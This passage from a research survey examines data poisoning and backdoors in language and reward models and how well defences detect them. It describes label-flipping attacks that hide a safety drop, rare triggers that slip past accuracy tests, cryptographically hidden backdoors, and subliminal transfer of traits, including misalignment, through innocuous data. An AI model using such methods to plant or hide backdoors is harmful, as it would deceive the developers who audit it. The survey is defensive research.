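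Shi and colleagues also showed that an attacker could use the scores. Flipping the labels on the 5% of pairs most useful for learning safety reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy to 71.8%. Its chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the drop in safety.

SAFER would probably overlook a rare marker, because the constant $C$ in its contrast score shrinks the scores of features that are seldom active. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. At that rate, if a marker's feature were active throughout the better response in 0.1% of pairs, and as strongly as a typical feature, it would score about 0.11. The top safety feature scored 0.59. Even if the marker ranked high enough for GPT-4o to see it, SAFER would discard it as irrelevant to safety, so an audit for poison would also need to examine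 features that are strange but don't look dangerous.

### Retraining on trusted data

If an audit finds a problem, the developer can continue training the model on data they trust. This has had mixed results in studies of image classifiers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of their backdoor against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 81.5%. Wang, Geng and colleagues found a similar drop, from 93.8% to 86.5%. But in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, the same method cut the success rate from 97.5% to 3.6%.

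The choice of trusted data may explain the difference. Shejwalkar and colleagues reused labeled images from the original training, and the classifier had presumably already learned these. The study with the better result used additional clean data. If that is the reason, a reward model's developer should pay for new annotations instead of reusing the old ones. A few thousand would cost at least a few thousand dollars at the prices Lambert gives.

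Retraining the reward model from the original language model on only the annotated pairs would remove everything it learned from the unlabeled pool, including what was useful. In SSRM's case, the Llama model would lose about 15 points on RewardBench. Retraining also wouldn't remove any poison already in the original language model.

### What each defence has faced

The table lists the kind of data and attack in each test.

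| Defence | Tested on | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Image datasets | None; the researchers counted matching files |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Wikipedia's edit history | None; estimated from past edits |
| Clustering and Carlini's influence test | Image classifiers | The chain attack, without changes to evade the defence |
| UPure and Backdoor Invalidator | Image classifiers | Existing triggers |
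| Loss filters, outlier detection and ALIBI | Reward models, including one for language | Flipped labels |
| Partition voting | Image classifiers | Any attack up to the guaranteed size |
| SAFER's data cleaning | Language reward models | None; ordinary annotated data |
| Retraining on trusted data | Image classifiers | Existing triggers |

Hashes and partition voting are the only two defences whose protection holds even if the attacker knows about them. Each has a narrow guarantee, and neither relies on judging whether a text looks suspicious. For the other defences, success against an existing attack is only weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who has read about them.

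## What can detection not rule out?

A search that finds no poison doesn't prove that the data is clean. Some reasons for this apply fully to an attacker who can only plant data, while others apply only if the attacker trains the model or supplies most of its training text.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, about the number that gave language models a gibberish backdoor, in a corpus of a billion. The developer has a very good filter, which catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags

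$$0.99 \times 250 \approx 248 \text{ planted documents}$$

$$0.001 \times 999{,}999{,}750 \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ clean documents}$$

A flagged document therefore has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being planted. At a minute per document, one reviewer would need about eight working years to read all the flagged documents. Counting the flags wouldn't reveal the attack either. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the number of flagged clean documents will typically vary by about 1,000 between similar corpora, so an extra 248 flags would not stand out.

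However, the developer can delete every flagged document without reading any of them. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three planted documents, too few for the gibberish attack. The low base rate makes it hard to tell whether anyone attacked, but a good filter can still remove enough of the poison to prevent the attack from working.

The next table applies the same filter to a smaller pool, and then adds a second, equally good filter to the web corpus.

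| Data | Planted items flagged | Clean items flagged | Share of flagged items that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus, 250 planted in a billion | 248 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| Same corpus, items flagged by both filters | 245 | 1,000 | 20% |
| SSRM's pool, 656 planted in 656,000 | 649 | 655 | 50% |

The second row is optimistic because it assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, when both would probably flag the same odd but harmless pages. The last row shows that base rates matter much less for a pool of preference pairs, where a person could review all the flagged pairs in a few days.

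The 99% catch rate is harder to achieve. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on instruction data. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. But the filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and the judge flagged 7.8%, which would mean 36 million and 78 million false alarms in a billion documents. Against a subtler attack, the filter caught at most 5.1% of the poison and the judge at most 1.2%, a smaller share than the judge flagged in the clean dataset.

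### Why average accuracy misses targeted poison

Developers also test the finished model, but an average gives little weight to rare inputs. If a share $q$ of the test comparisons contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,a_{\text{triggered}}$$

Suppose a reward model gets 90% of ordinary comparisons right and every comparison containing the trigger wrong. If one comparison in 1,000 contains the trigger, the model's accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.9%. On a test the size of RewardBench (2,985 comparisons), chance alone could easily move the result by a full percentage point.

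A rarer trigger may not appear in the test. If it occurs naturally in one comparison in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Even then, one wrong answer among thousands of ordinary errors would not look suspicious.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier and tests it on held-out customers. The test measures accuracy on typical applications, but the supplier may have built the classifier to approve a few unusual ones. Someone who poisons a reward model's data can exploit the same weakness without supplying the model. Such a test may also underestimate the damage, because a response that is rare in the test can become common if it earns reward during policy training.

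### When a planted feature looks natural

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these photographs became more likely to label a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. But an unpoisoned dataset could contain the same pattern, since some cats are photographed wearing hats, and a test that looks only at the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases.

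An attacker might not need to plant anything. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". This works like a backdoor, although nobody had tampered with the training data.

Classical statistics can identify outliers if it starts with a description of normal data, such as a bell curve. No comparable description exists for photographs or web text, so defences rely on other assumptions. Some assume that planted examples look unusual inside the network, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that the poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, although clean-label poison can improve it. Partition voting assumes that a model can predict well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt this for real datasets, where many useful features are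 rare.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ measure how well a model does on unseen examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the images contained a red square. Their detection method uses an approximation that takes less compute to find the examples that share the strongest feature, then removes them. They report that it works against a range of standard attacks. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method may flag that feature instead. They accept this because the natural feature would make a better trigger.

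That reasoning is less reassuring for a reward model. A weak preference for a marker could still matter, because policy training can exploit a small difference in scores many thousands of times.

The ambiguity applies fully to an attacker who can only plant data. Suppose a careful contributor to a question-and-answer site ends every good answer with the same friendly phrase. Their posts would form the same pattern as the planted pairs in the toy reward model, where the better response carries the marker. A planted page that praises a printer can read exactly like a review by a satisfied customer.

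A developer can sometimes fix a reward model without knowing whether someone poisoned it deliberately. Rewarding a stock phrase is a fault whoever caused it, and a developer who knows about the phrase can decide that it deserves no reward. Praise for a particular printer is harder to judge, because the printer may be good. The developer then needs evidence from outside the text, such as a record showing that one account wrote all the reviews praising it.

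### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result about an attacker who trains the model. Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In the bank's case, the trainer could sell customers tiny changes to their applications that form a valid signature and guarantee a loan.

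Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original is as hard as forging a digital signature, so testing more inputs doesn't help. Someone who reads the classifier's weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that is hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. It works for a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that modern cryptography assumes is infeasible. The trainer doesn't have to tamper with the training data or the training algorithm. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show that anyone can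 hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

Someone who plants web pages or preference pairs controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would usually leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers from labeled examples, a defender can learn it the same way. The defender needs access to the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, poisoning can't install it.

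Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 planted triggers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new lists.

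The proof also covers poisoned preference pairs. It probably extends to unlabeled pairs with a marker on the better response, since a defender with enough marked and unmarked responses could build similar pairs. But the defender has to get those responses first, and Kaneko's result doesn't show how. It covers reconstructing the rule for a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, and the defender got examples by running an existing search method on the attacked model. This worked for sets of up to about eight strings but mostly failed for ten.

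For planted data, the cryptographic limit therefore seems much less relevant than base rates or ambiguity. It matters more for developers who build reward models on downloaded weights, because the publisher of those weights controlled how they were trained.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might remove a backdoor that no test can find. It compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

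Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

$$(x+u) + (y-u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. Each operation receives random-looking numbers, so each is wrong about 15% of the time, even if $P$ always fails on the original $x$ and $y$. All three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

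The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks whose true answers closely follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The user can check any assumption the proofs make about the suspect model, so the attacker may design it in any way.

Human preferences have no known structure of this kind. If a developer compared responses A and B indirectly, by comparing each with a random response C, any marker in A would still be present when the model compared A with C.

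### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters and human reviewers look for suspicious text, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can leave none. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data with no apparent connection to the trait.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a student model, built on the same model as the teacher, on the remaining sequences. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

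*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers. It chose them in 91.1% after training on numbers from the biased teacher, compared with 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

A simplified calculation shows why sharing a base model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$. If $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ by about $J\delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

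$$\delta \cdot J^\top J\,\delta = \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from a different base model, because its outputs then depend on the weights differently.

Later experiments show that a shared base model makes a large difference but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences and compared them with controls whose teachers had no planted preference. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases. Every row uses versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters except the last, which pairs Pythia with another model family, OLMo.

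| What the teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

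The effect can also be fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from teachers prompted to have a preference in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer usually disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13.0% without them. In their experiments, transfer also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of the small Pythia model.

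### Do filtering and paraphrasing stop it?

Gisler and colleagues asked biased teachers to paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, though the effect was small or uncertain for the other three animals. Training on sentences that criticised dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

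In that experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases itself. Draganov and colleagues instead tested paraphrasing as a defence, using a different model to rewrite every example. Their poisoned text consisted of answers to ordinary instructions and could carry a planted sentiment from one model family to another. Paraphrasing reduced how often the student model named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 80% to 60% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 24% for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. But it did not reduce GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for the United Kingdom. A judge that knew the target and the nature of the attack caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

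None of the 11 data-level defences tested stopped the attack reliably. Questioning the finished model worked better. When the planted preference was always active, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference needed a trigger.

However, every training example was poisoned in most of these experiments, which is far more than someone who controls 0.1% of a pool could poison. The attack's strength also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the gibberish backdoor's.

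Other defences are based on how the data changes the model. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example contributed to a known preference, then removed the most influential examples. This worked well for one model's preference for dogs but less well for its preference for elephants, and ranking whole examples was often useless in another model. The method also requires the developer to know which preference to look for.

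The method in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) doesn't require this knowledge. They fine-tuned the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and recorded how the weights changed each time. Changes needed for a particular task varied between datasets, while the hidden trait produced a similar change every time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

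$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Removing this direction suppressed animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with little effect on its task performance. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher and a trait that appears consistently, so it might not work on a public pool with many authors or on a backdoor with a trigger.

### Generated responses and hidden preferences in scores

Pools of model-written responses can meet the shared-base condition by accident. GRAM's first stage, for example, trains a future reward model to generate unlabeled responses, much as a student model learns to imitate its teacher's outputs. If a biased version of the same base model wrote many of those responses, the reward model might inherit the bias. An attacker could download an open model, give it a preference and publish its output, but would probably need to supply a large share of the pool.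 Nobody appears to have tested this on a reward model.

Choosing among genuine preference pairs can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected pairs that seemed unrelated to a target behaviour, yet training on them with DPO produced that behaviour, even in a different model. In the paper's own experiments, the selection kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Only someone who decides what stays in the dataset, such as its publisher, could do this, because an outsider who adds a few pairs can't remove the rest.

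A judge model can also pass a hidden preference to a policy through scores alone. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of numbers or invented words written by a student policy. The student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's in 17 of 48 combinations of models, animals and types of list. The shifts were small. The relative likelihood of two animal names typically differed by about 7% between students whose judges preferred different animals, and the shifts often had no measurable effect on the students' answers.

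The judge scored each list by how likely it found the list, whereas a reward model normally learns its scores from comparisons, so the size of the effect could differ. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so building the reward model and the policy on different base models might make poisoning by this route less effective. However, Draganov and colleagues did find transfer between families, which suggests that separate base models would offer less protection when the text is ordinary prose.
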